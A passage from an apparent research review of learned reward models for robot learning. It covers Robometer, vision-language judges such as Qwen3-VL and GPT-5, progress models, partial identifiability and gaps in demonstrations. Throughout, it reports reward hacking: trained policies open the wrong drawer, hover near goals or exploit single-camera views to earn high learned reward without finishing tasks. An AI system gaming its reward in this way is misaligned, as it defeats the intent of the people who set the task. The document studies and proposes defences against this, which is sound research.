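The published recipe is the closest of the three to the progress rewards discussed so far. The reward at each step is the progress estimate minus a fixed penalty, and the attempt ends when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, that test stopped 89 per cent of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of the real successes.

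Robometer had looked accurate before training. Over all of the initial policy's attempts, the probability that it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure was 0.850, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the failures were easy to recognise because the arm achieved little. When the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures, the probability was 0.539.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under that penalty is

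π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

where τ is an attempt, r(τ) is its learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Attempts with high scores become more common at the expense of those with low scores. On the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt had the average score of its group and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. The measured values after training were 27 and 25. Robometer did not have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. It only had to score it well above an ordinary failure.

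Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict the results of a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by position, so training could favour stacks of the decoy over stacks of the target. Before training, they correctly predicted that Robometer would encourage the wrong stack only in the one arrangement of three where the decoy stood in the higher-scoring position. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to zero in each of the other two, so moving the cubes was enough to produce or prevent the exploit.

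Wrong-drawer failures also increased with optimisation pressure, becoming more common as training moved the drawer policy further from its starting point. In another version of the experiment, a small network chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each steering the unchanged policy towards different movements. Under one training algorithm, the network settled on the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and success fell in both runs, much as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

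The behaviour also transferred to a real arm. In 120 attempts per reward, policies trained in simulation on Robometer's success estimate opened the wrong drawer 24.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10.0 per cent for policies trained on the true reward and 8.3 per cent for the initial policy. This shows that an exploit learned in simulation can transfer to a real robot. Because no training took place on the real robot, it does not show that a robot would find the exploit in the much smaller number of attempts that real-world training allows.

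### General vision-language models as judges

Some researchers skip training a reward model and use a general vision-language model to judge whether the robot has succeeded. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, did this for a simulated arm that had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, received a few images and output 1 for done or 0 for not done, which served as the reward. The policy learned with imitation-bootstrapped reinforcement learning, which starts from an imitation policy, learns a second policy, and at each step takes whichever policy's action has the higher estimated value. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task.

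Gumbsch and colleagues attribute this to false positives, but their figures suggest that missed successes mattered as well. In clips from three successful demonstrations, the model output "done" for 5.3 per cent of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg and only 0.6 per cent of those in which it was. An unfinished state was therefore about nine times as likely to be rewarded as a finished one, which gave a policy that maximised this reward a reason to avoid finishing.

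Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction given to the model and leaves the model itself alone. A second vision-language model sees a labelled demonstration, the current instruction and some of the mistakes it caused, then proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it scores higher on

objective = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it recognises as finished. After ten searches of 100 steps each, the program selects the best instruction. The table shows the effect, in per cent, on clips from the demonstrations.

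| Task | Finished clips recognised: before | After | Unfinished clips rewarded: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100 | 68.8 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Place a nut on a peg | 0.6 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 41.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

The small weight of 0.01 explains the last row. The original instruction scores 0.986 + 0.01 × 0.333 = 0.989, and the new one scores 1 + 0.01 × 0.067 = 1.001, although it misses 14 of every 15 finished clips. Gumbsch and colleagues chose the small weight to prioritise avoiding false positives, which can lead a policy to seek out states that only look successful. An instruction that rejected every clip would score 1, so they ran several searches to avoid ending up with such an instruction.

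The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look because they come from the same three demonstrations that the search used to choose the instruction. The demonstrations also all succeeded, so the unfinished clips show a competent robot partway through the task rather than the failed attempts of a policy in training.

Policy training is a better test. Here the model gave a single reward at the end of each attempt. On four simulated tasks, with ten runs each, the new instructions raised success by up to 40 per cent over the original ones, and on one task they worked nearly as well as the true reward. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, policies trained with the new instruction succeeded about as often as those trained on the true reward. After about 100 attempts, the success rate with the new instruction was 20 per cent higher than with the original. But the true reward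 in that experiment was itself approximate, because it checked whether the gripper had come within 2.5 centimetres horizontally and 3.5 centimetres vertically of a target position, not whether the lid was on the pot.

Some of the new instructions also describe something other than the task. One instruction for closing a box with its cover doesn't mention the cover. Under that instruction, the model should answer "done" if the gripper has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that odd descriptions like this fit how the model perceives the scene, and policies trained with alternative instructions did about equally well. A stronger optimiser might still satisfy the box instruction while leaving the box open.

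Policies can also exploit a reward model that scores images from a single camera. In a student project at Stanford, a simulated arm had to move its gripper to a red target, and Gemma-3, an open model from Google, scored the images. From one viewpoint, a gripper well in front of the target or behind it can appear to touch it. After training, more than 80 per cent of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, and only 7 per cent of attempts reached the target. When the students added a second viewpoint to half of the simulations, 41 per cent of attempts reached it. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the project covered one task with few training runs and the students also give the success rate as 0 in one passage. The exploit itself is believable because the final positions line up with the camera and the pattern disappeared when the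 students added a view.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *SOLE-R1*. They trained policies from scratch on 40 manipulation tasks, most of them simulated, with no demonstrations and no signal of true success. The optimiser was DrQ-v2, which learns from camera images, and the reward at each step was a model's estimate of progress. Policies rewarded by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general models from 2025, succeeded at least half the time on only 7 and 5 tasks. Policies rewarded by the researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, did so on 24. Its training labels came from distances in a simulator and the order of frames in real videos.

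To see why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress a model predicted with the highest true reward the policy achieved. With GPT-5 and Gemini, most failures combined high predicted progress with low true reward, which the researchers classify as reward hacking. With SOLE-R1, both were more often low, meaning that the reward was too flat or noisy to learn from. The models all missed brief events, misjudged objects partly out of view, and gave credit for an object that was merely close to its goal or lined up with it.

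These results are good evidence that such models overrate unfinished attempts, but weaker evidence of how much the policies exploited the models' errors. One badly misjudged frame can raise the maximum enough to make a whole attempt look successful. The policies were also rewarded with the progress estimate itself at every step, which can favour hovering near the goal even when the estimates are right. Newer general models may make fewer of these mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a particularly simple one, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt where the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut.

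### Trained progress models

General models might do badly simply because nobody trained them to estimate progress. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Robo-Dopamine, a model that had been trained to do so. The study froze the model and used its score to train policies on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The optimiser was soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions. Each task had five runs of 300,000 steps, with ten test attempts every 5,000 steps.

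The policies solved neither task. On the microwave task, many saved policies earned a high model reward but rarely or never succeeded. Over the last quarter of training, the average model reward, rescaled from 0 to 1, exceeded the success rate by 0.222. The fifth of saved policies that the model scored highest succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time on average. With the researchers' own reward, which compares the robot's movement with the movement expected in a successful attempt, the gap was 0.001 and the top fifth succeeded every time.

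This looks very different from Robo-Dopamine's success on real robots, but Tan and colleagues had added a completion reward and potential-based shaping, and trained for far fewer attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the standardised score directly as the reward at every step. Robo-Dopamine also worked from a single camera in the simulated tests. On a separate set of 400 real recordings, Zhang and colleagues' average Robo-Dopamine score ranked failures above successes more often than the reverse. The policies may therefore have exploited a model that was already unreliable in this setting, with a conversion formula that made the problem worse. The 0.5 per cent figure adds little, since hardly any of the policies succeeded.

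A poor reward can also hurt training without any sign of exploitation. Yang and colleagues compared Robometer's progress reward with a plain success reward on a real two-armed robot. After 90 practice attempts at handing over an object, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, compared with 14 of 30 for the success reward, and it was also behind after 30 and 60 attempts. On the other three tasks, the two rewards were fairly close by the end. The researchers blame unreliable progress estimates, but they did not report how Robometer's reward changed during the hand-over training. The policy may have found behaviour that Robometer scored too highly, or it may have learned from noise.

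They do show that progress models can score a failed attempt almost as highly as a successful one. They compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a garment, awarding a point each time a model's progress estimate reached a new high. The failed attempt earned 88 per cent as many points as the successful one with Robometer, and 84 per cent with Robo-Dopamine. This is a single pair of recordings, and no policy had been trained to produce the failure.

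### The cases by type of label

The table groups the main cases by the labels used to train the reward model. In every row, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained, though Cabi and colleagues refitted theirs between rounds.

| Labels behind the reward | Experiment | Optimiser | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences computed from the game score | Ibarz and colleagues | Q-learning with demonstrations | Predicted reward rose and true score fell in three of nine games |
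| None for the task (general model) | Gumbsch and colleagues | Imitation-bootstrapped learning | Predicted reward rose, with no true success |
| None for the task (general models) | Schroeder and colleagues | DrQ-v2 | High predicted progress was the main type of failure |
| Progress and preferences between recordings (Robometer) | Luo and colleagues | PPO | Success and wrong-object failures rose together |
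| Step-by-step progress (Robo-Dopamine) | Zhang and colleagues, *Dream2Reward* | Soft actor-critic | High reward with almost no success |
| Progress curves drawn by people | Cabi and colleagues | Offline learning from stored recordings | Early policies earned high reward for unwanted behaviour |

The clearest cases of learned reward diverging from true reward involve rewards learned from preferences and general models with no training on the task. How far these results apply to rewards trained on human progress annotations depends on what caused the error.

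Perception errors should carry over. A person would give no credit for opening the wrong drawer, but that judgement helps only if the recordings include wrong drawers and the network learns to distinguish them from the right one. The same is true of a gripper that only appears to touch its target, and correct labels do not add depth information to a camera image.

Errors built into computed labels should matter less when people label progress. People lower their progress values when a robot drops something, whereas a label based on elapsed time keeps rising. But human labels can introduce other mistakes. The annotators in Pong rewarded hitting the ball because it looked like useful play, and a progress annotator could similarly give too much credit for a neat grasp that makes the next step harder.

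The last row of the table is the most direct evidence that human progress labels alone do not prevent exploitation. But Cabi and colleagues did not plot the learned reward against true success during training, and they corrected the model after each round. Their results therefore don't show how far the learned reward and true success would have diverged without those corrections.

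## What happens in parts of a task the demonstrations do not cover?

A reward model also scores states that do not appear in its training recordings, and how reliable those scores are depends on what the recordings lack. The table lists five kinds of gap for a robot that must put a cup on a shelf.

| Gap | Example | What the model can infer | What it cannot infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations stop early | Every recording ends with the cup in mid-air | The order of the steps up to that point | Where the cup should go next |
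| A stage is missing | Recordings show the cup in the gripper and later on a shelf inside a cupboard, but never the opening of the door | That the cup on the shelf is further along | What has to happen in between |
| Start positions or objects are missing | Every recording shows the same white cup on the left of the table | What progress looks like with that cup in that place | Whether the cup's colour, shape or position matters |
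| Failures and recoveries are missing | Nobody drops the cup | What a smooth success looks like | How much progress a drop undoes, and whether the robot can recover |
| Better solutions are missing | The operator's joystick moves the arm along one axis at a time | Which final state is the goal | Whether a diagonal shortcut counts as progress |

More recordings of the same kind don't help, because a thousand demonstrations that all end in mid-air contain no more information about the shelf than ten do. The model can fill the gap only with information from other sources, such as other tasks or the robot's own attempts.

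### A demonstration that stops at 60 per cent

Suppose that every recording of the cup task ends with the cup in mid-air on its way to the shelf. A person who knows the task would give the last frame about 0.6, just as workers in the tea study gave low final values to unfinished attempts. Time-based labelling gives the same frame T/T = 1.0. If a network reproduces these labels exactly, the robot gets the following rewards for stopping there:

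| | Time labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward for reaching the mid-air state, if the reward is the change in progress | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reward for each further step in that state, if the reward is progress itself | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Most that finishing the task could add to the score | 0 | 0.4 |
| Counts as finished if the threshold is 0.95 | Yes | No |

With time labels, the robot earns no more reward by continuing. If a system also uses the score to detect success, as Robo-Dopamine does, it will end the attempt and reward the robot as if it had finished the task. The human label prevents this false positive.

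However, it gives the model no information about the missing 40 per cent. Both models below match the human labels perfectly and differ only in states that nobody labelled.

| State | Human label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in mid-air, where the recordings stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cup above the shelf | – | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cup on the shelf | – | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Cup in the sink | – | 0.3 | 1.0 |

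If the reward is the change in score, a policy trained on model A gets the most reward by putting the cup on the shelf. With model B, putting the cup on the shelf gets a total reward of 0.4, less than the 0.6 for stopping in mid-air, and putting it in the sink gets the most. Testing the models on more recordings of the same kind would not reveal this difference, since those recordings would also stop in mid-air.

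The annotator knew that the cup belonged on the shelf, but the model received only the number. A value of 0.6 implies that part of the task remains, without identifying the remaining steps or what they look like to a camera. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, a progress model must infer which parts of the task are complete, what is happening now, and how far the robot still is from the goal. Estimating that distance requires some information about the goal. A written instruction or a picture of the finished task could provide it, but the model would have to recognise the later states from what it learnt elsewhere.

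Human labels help more when only some recordings are incomplete, because the complete ones cover the rest of the task. Suppose that half of the recordings stop in mid-air and the other half finish, with the robot advancing at a steady rate. Time labels give the mid-air state 1.0 in the short recordings and 0.6 in the complete ones, so a network predicts roughly the average, 0.8. The cup above the shelf appears only in the complete recordings, with a label of 0.7. The score falls from 0.8 to 0.7 as the robot moves towards the shelf, and a policy may stop before the score drops. With human labels, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

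### Many rewards fit the same data

Models A and B are an example of partial identifiability, meaning the data narrow the reward to a set of candidates but not to a single one. This happens even with complete demonstrations, but gaps make it worse because candidates that match on every recorded state may differ completely on the others.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint. An expert demonstration rules out every reward under which the expert's behaviour would be poor. A person's preference for one recording over another rules out every reward that ranks them the other way round. A progress annotation would also be a constraint, since it fixes the score of one state. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set F.

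Most methods take an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

x* = argminₓ max_{r ∈ F} L(r, x)

Here L(r, x) is the loss from answering x if r is the true reward. The answer x could be a policy, a reward function or a single number. The solution is simple when the question is how much better one policy is than another. Let m and M be the smallest and largest differences in expected return between the two policies across all rewards in F. The best answer is then (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2.

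In one illustration, Alice, a simulated person, likes some objects along a road more than others, and the algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers one driving policy to another. Six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm estimated 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have given an error as large as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

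The same calculation applies to the truncated cup recordings. The human labels set the score of the mid-air state at 0.6, but the score of the cup on the shelf could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Finishing could therefore be worth anything from 0.6 less than stopping to 0.4 more. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, −0.1, with an error of at most 0.5. The true value is +0.4, so the cautious estimate has the wrong sign and is off by 0.5, the maximum possible.

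The approach is therefore more useful for detecting a gap than for filling one. If the range is wide and includes zero, a laboratory can't determine from its data whether finishing is better than stopping. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no safe answer and need either more feedback or a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm assumes a finite list of states and actions, and it compares two given policies. Computing the feasible set for a network that scores camera images would be much harder.

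### Which recordings would be enough?

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) gives a partial answer for tasks with several stages. The paper is about reward machines. A reward machine is a small diagram of a task in which each node is a stage and certain events move the robot from one node to another. If a robot patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order, the current node shows which room comes next. The robot's position alone isn't enough to determine this, because the robot may cross the same corridor at several stages.

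The method has to infer the stages from the expert's actions, without seeing rewards or stage labels. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must have led to different stages. For example, if the robot in the corridor turns left after visiting A but right after visiting A and B, the two histories must lead to different nodes. Each such pair of histories rules out some candidate machines, and a logic solver finds the ones that remain.

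Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than a certain length rule out nothing further. That length is

l* = (number of states) × (maximum number of nodes)²

The proof compares a candidate machine with the true one. Each step of a history has a combination of the robot's state, the true machine's node and the candidate's node. There are at most l* such combinations, so a longer history must repeat one. Removing the steps between the repeats leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination, and any mistake in the candidate would already have appeared in that shorter history.

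On a grid of 16 cells with a four-node machine, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In the patrol experiment, histories of up to nine steps were enough for the method to recover the four stages and the layout of the rooms, apart from the arbitrary names of the nodes and labels. It still had to consider about 414 million pairs of histories, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. A second version queries only the pairs that split the remaining candidates most evenly. It reached histories of 13 steps with 292,000 pairs and found the right set of machines in 96.6 per cent of trials.

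The result concerns the length of the histories and assumes complete coverage. The method needs the expert's action probabilities after every history up to the length limit, including histories the expert would rarely produce. If every recording of the patrol stopped in room B, there would be no histories from the later stages to compare, so the method could not distinguish a four-room patrol from a two-room one. The experiments used only small grid worlds, and the work focuses on the order of the stages and leaves the reward for each stage to earlier methods.

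### A stage that nobody demonstrated

A reward model can sometimes use what it learned from other tasks to infer the reward for a stage missing from the demonstrations. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated tasks with known rewards. One part of the network condenses a set of recorded demonstrations into a description of the task, and another part uses this description to predict the reward for a given state. For each of 1,280 training tasks, the network received 100 recordings and 10,000 randomly chosen states with their true rewards. These states did not have to appear in the recordings.

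In the most relevant experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the goal, without picking up or placing anything. The score measures how much closer to the goal the object ended up, where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means exactly at the goal. A policy trained on the reward inferred from these demonstrations scored 0.82 on average over 30 trials, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods scored zero or less.

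This is a good result for recordings that leave out most of the task. However, the reward model had learnt what earns reward in picking and placing, including grasping, from the labelled states of other tasks, and it needed the gestures only to locate the goal. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states for each, the score on a harder set of recordings was 0.02, compared with 0.78 for the full training set. That comparison reduces the data for all stages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of losing one.

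When the labelled states did not cover all the regions a policy might explore, the inferred rewards were sometimes hackable, with false peaks where a policy could settle without completing the task. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute most of their method's failures to gaps in the data. They prove that the method approaches the best possible reward as data accumulate, but the proof assumes that the labelled states can come from anywhere in the state space, so it does not rule out this problem.

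The usual defence of keeping a policy close to the demonstrations doesn't work either, because a policy that stayed close to the demonstrated gestures would never pick anything up. The researchers suggest keeping the policy close to the labelled states instead, or labelling the states it visits. All of their labels came from a simulator. To get similar coverage from human progress annotations, people would have to label states from every stage of many tasks.

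Other experiments remove smaller pieces of the demonstrations. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, taught simulated robots to walk, run and swim from demonstrations that kept only every fifth state. They rewarded the robots for reaching states that looked familiar. A set of networks learned to compress and reconstruct the demonstrated states, and a state earned a high reward if its reconstruction error was low and none if the error exceeded a threshold. When they spaced the states further apart, up to 25 steps in one environment, performance generally declined only slightly.

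That test uses fewer recorded states but keeps some from every part of the route. A state halfway between two recorded ones probably resembles both, but this would not be true of states in a stage that was missing entirely. Even with every part covered, one of the simulated robots stayed near the start, because the networks classified states there as familiar but not the ones further on. A stricter threshold could remove the reward near the start, but it also widened the distance to the next rewarded region. When the threshold was too loose, a policy trained on the familiarity reward earned nearly the maximum of that reward while its true reward was low.

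The most direct solution is to request a demonstration of the stage that causes trouble. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues had people mark subgoals that every successful route must pass through, such as the doorway between two rooms. The method learns an initial reward from one or two demonstrations of the entire task. The agent then attempts each subtask in turn. If it needs more than the minimum number of steps plus a fixed allowance, it requests a demonstration of that subtask alone. The reward model learns from the new demonstration and from the failed attempt.

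On three grid worlds and a car-parking task with about 5,000 states, this approach needed fewer demonstrated steps than requesting a demonstration of the full task each time. The choice of subgoals mattered, since random ones worked on a 12 × 12 grid but not on a 16 × 16 one. A shortest-path program produced the demonstrations, so the experiments don't measure how much effort a person would save. The method also depends on someone knowing the stages, so a person who marks the cupboard door as a subgoal has already identified the gap.

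### New objects and the reasons behind a demonstration

When demonstrations cover only a few objects, a reward model can learn the wrong preference from them. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) give the example of a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot might learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. Both rewards fit the demonstrations, but only the first penalizes carrying a dry book over the laptop.

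A learned reward that captures the right preference for familiar objects may still return arbitrary values for new ones. For example, a network that has learnt to reward packing paintbrushes into a bag for an art class has no basis for scoring modelling clay. It may also score a washing-up brush above the clay, because the brush looks more like a paintbrush.

GIFT leaves the reward function unchanged and relabels objects in the new scene as ones familiar from training. A language model, GPT-4o, compares demonstrations that the person preferred with ordinary movements in the same scene and summarises the difference, for example as "pack art supplies". At test time, it checks whether each new object serves that purpose. If the object does, GIFT treats it as its counterpart from training, such as clay as a paintbrush. If not, GIFT treats it as a distractor. The original reward function then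 scores the relabelled scene.

The researchers used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They measured how often the reward picked the trajectory in a pair that a simulated person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next-best method by 20 per cent on packing a backpack and storing items in a drawer, and by 7 per cent on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, where the purpose is simpler. In ranking tests on a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay.

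These experiments test whether the reward can rank trajectories, which is easier than staying accurate when a policy is trained to maximise it. A false match would give an irrelevant object full credit, and a policy could learn to pack that object every time. The paper also derives a bound on the error from translation, but the bound assumes that objects the language model judges similar deserve similar rewards. If the model wrongly matches a toothbrush to a paintbrush, that assumption fails and the bound no longer holds. The method also received written descriptions of the objects, so it didn't have to recognise them from camera images.

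Matching objects by purpose may also transfer too much. A lump of clay belongs in the bag for the same reason as a paintbrush, but a gripper must hold it differently. If a reward model rewards the grasp as well as the final position, the paintbrush is a poor guide to grasping the clay.

### Failures that never appear in the demonstrations

Successful demonstrations contain no states from which a robot can't recover, such as an object having fallen off the table. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls these trap states. A reward model trained only on successes may give trap states high rewards if they look like states along a successful route.

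TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations, trains a policy and then adds the policy's own attempts to the data. A state at step t gets the label w(t) if the attempt succeeded and −w(t) if it failed, where

w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^{αt} − 1)/(e^{αT} − 1))ᵗ

T is the length of the attempt and α controls how quickly the weight rises. With T = 100 and α = 0.1, the weight is 0.01 at step 25, 0.29 at step 50 and almost exactly 1 at step 80. The early part of an attempt therefore gets little credit or blame, which makes sense because successes and failures often begin the same way.

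The labels still depend on timing, however. If time runs out while the cup is directly above the shelf, that state gets a label close to −1, although the robot was nearly finished. Successful attempts give almost the same state a high positive label, and the network averages the two. The method works best when failures end in states that successful attempts don't reach, such as when an object falls off a table.

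In a maze with traps, the policy's average return was 253, compared with 196 for the best of six other methods. In a harder maze, the figures were 201 and 114. Policies also took shortcuts that none of the 35 demonstrations had shown, probably because the labels hardly penalise the early part of an unfamiliar route. Without the failed attempts in training, policies learned more slowly and their final results were slightly worse.

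In another test, the demonstrations all deliberately ended in one grid cell of the maze, and the goal was then allowed to appear in that cell, in three cells or anywhere. The method's average return was 253 with one cell, 240 with three and 221 with any position. The next-best method in the original setting fell from 196 to 123. The reward model kept learning from attempts with the new goals, so the test measures how well it adapts rather than how well it generalises from the demonstrations alone. Training also required a label for whether each new attempt had succeeded, which on a real robot would have to come from a person or a reliable success detector.

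### Solutions the demonstrator could not reach

A demonstrator may understand the task perfectly and still show a poor way of doing it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators whose controls limit what they can show. One such control is a joystick that moves an arm along a single axis at a time, so the arm travels in slow, separate segments even though it could take a direct route.

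LfCD-GRIP builds on an earlier method that learns how close each state is to the goal. A demonstrated state at step t gets the label δ^(T−t), where T is the final step and δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a state 20 steps from the goal gets a label of 0.12 and a state 4 steps away gets 0.66. The reward is the change in this value as predicted by the network. To prevent false positives, the earlier method also trains the network to give zero to states from the robot's own attempts. But shortcuts pass through states that no demonstration contains, so this training also removes the reward for them.

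LfCD-GRIP looks for familiar states at both ends of the unfamiliar stretch. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off, and counts a state as familiar if the predictions vary no more than they do for the demonstrations. Between two familiar states, it estimates the distance to the goal by assuming the robot advanced steadily. If one end is 20 steps from the goal and the other is 4, the state halfway between them in time is treated as 12 steps away and gets 0.9¹² = 0.28 instead of zero. Unfamiliar stretches without a familiar state at each end still get zero.

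In a small grid world, the demonstrator could move only along the top row and down the right-hand column, while the robot could also move diagonally. Only LfCD-GRIP found the diagonal route. In a maze where the demonstrator had a tenth of the robot's acceleration, LfCD-GRIP reached the goal in 100 steps on average, compared with 113 for the earlier method. On a real arm, a policy trained in simulation completed a picking task in 12 seconds, while a policy that imitated the joystick demonstrations took 100. These figures measure how long the task took, so the policies weren't simply exploiting the learned score.

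Like time-based labels, the method assumes steady progress, so if the arm knocks over a glass while moving between two familiar states, the states in between still get rising scores. Low variation is also an imperfect sign of reliability, because a network can be consistently wrong. A misjudged state that passes the test would become an endpoint, and its error would affect the scores along the route.

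The method needs demonstrations that reach the goal because it measures every label back from the goal. If the cup recordings all stopped in mid-air, LfCD-GRIP would treat mid-air as the goal and might find a faster way to get there.

### Missing parts and noisy demonstrations

Papers often call both noisy and incomplete demonstrations "imperfect". A noisy demonstration of a complete task still contains evidence about every stage, and more recordings can help average out the noise. But more recordings don't help with a stage that none of them shows.

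Schwarzer and colleagues tested noise separately from the gestures. In one set of reaching demonstrations, the arm took a random action 87 per cent of the time, and the method still inferred a useful reward from a single recording. In another, the arm circled a point some distance from the real goal. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for policies trained on the true reward, because the network had learnt from other tasks how the circled point related to the real goal. Malomgré and Simoens also used poor demonstrators, and their policies outperformed those demonstrators in every environment tested, with help from the environment's own reward. These results are evidence of robustness to bad execution, but not that a reward model can score a stage it has never seen.

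The table includes only the experiments in which researchers withheld something on purpose.

| Experiment | What the demonstrations lacked | Where the missing information came from | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzer and colleagues, gestures | Picking up and placing the object | Labelled states from other tasks | A trained policy |
| Malomgré and Simoens | At least four of every five states | Similar states on either side of each gap, and usually the environment's reward | A trained policy |
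| Amin and colleagues | The test objects | A language model's general knowledge | Rankings of trajectories |
| Li and colleagues, TW-CRL | Most goal positions | New attempts with known outcomes | A trained policy |
| Li and colleagues, LfCD-GRIP | Fast or diagonal movements | The robot's own routes between familiar states | A trained policy |

None of these experiments trained a reward model on human progress annotations or recreated the truncated cup recordings, where the reward model has no data from the end of the task. The gesture experiment comes closest, but its reward model had already learnt about picking and placing from more than a thousand other tasks. A direct test would remove the same final stage from all of the reward model's training data, train a policy on the resulting reward, and count how often the robot finishes the task.

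## Which changes make the reward harder to exploit?

Most remedies involve training the reward model on examples of failure, lowering or withholding the reward in unfamiliar states, or continuing to correct the model while the policy trains. Gumbsch and colleagues instead reworded the instruction given to a general model, leaving the model itself unchanged.

### Making failures from successful recordings

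Marking errors by hand takes time, so many teams create artificial failures by playing successful recordings backwards. ReWiND, the model that recognised only 7 of 12 failed shirt-folding rollouts in the SARM tests, uses this technique. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use a version of it to train Robometer. They pick three moments in a recording, t₁ < t₂ < t₃. The artificial failure either runs forwards from t₁ to t₃ and then back to t₂, or runs backwards from t₃ to t₁. Every frame keeps its progress value from the original recording.

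If a clip from a 100-frame cup recording runs from frame 20 to frame 80 and then back to frame 50, its labels rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and then fall to 0.5. A model that raised its score with every new frame would get the last part wrong, so a model has to learn something about the scene to match the labels.

The method needs no extra labels, but the reversed clip contains only states from the original. When the cup recording runs backwards, the arm carries the cup to the table and sets it down gently. A real failure may leave the cup on its side, and rewinding never produces that image. Some reversed movements are also physically impossible. Water flows up from a cup into a jug, and a block that the gripper pushed across the table follows the gripper back as if glued to it. A model may learn to lower its score for these impossible movements and still miss the ways robots really lose progress.

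Another option is to keep the video and change the instruction. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboReward uses language models to write instructions that a recording does not satisfy. For example, a recording of a robot putting a cup on a shelf becomes a failed attempt to put it in the sink. Liang and colleagues similarly pair recordings from different tasks, choose the instruction for one, and give the other a progress value of 0. Every movement in these examples is real, but the robot is usually doing another task competently, whereas a policy in training misses objects, drops them and stalls.

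### Adding real failures

Robometer's training data also include real failures. The dataset contains over one million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and many of the failed attempts have no progress labels. Liang and colleagues instead show the model a failed attempt and a successful one with the same instruction, and train it to identify the better one. The full loss is

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

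where L_preference = −log P(better recording). If the model gives the better recording a probability of 0.6, this term is 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. Both recordings contain eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

However, a policy trains on the progress score rather than on these comparisons, and that score comes from a separate output of the same network. No term in the loss requires an unlabelled failure to get a lower progress score than a success, so the comparisons can lower the failure's score only indirectly, by changing the internal features that both outputs use.

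Liang and colleagues added one component at a time to test whether this works, using 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured rank agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model puts all failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order and −1 if it completely reverses the order.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful recordings | Rank agreement between attempts | Average gap between success and failure scores |
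|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

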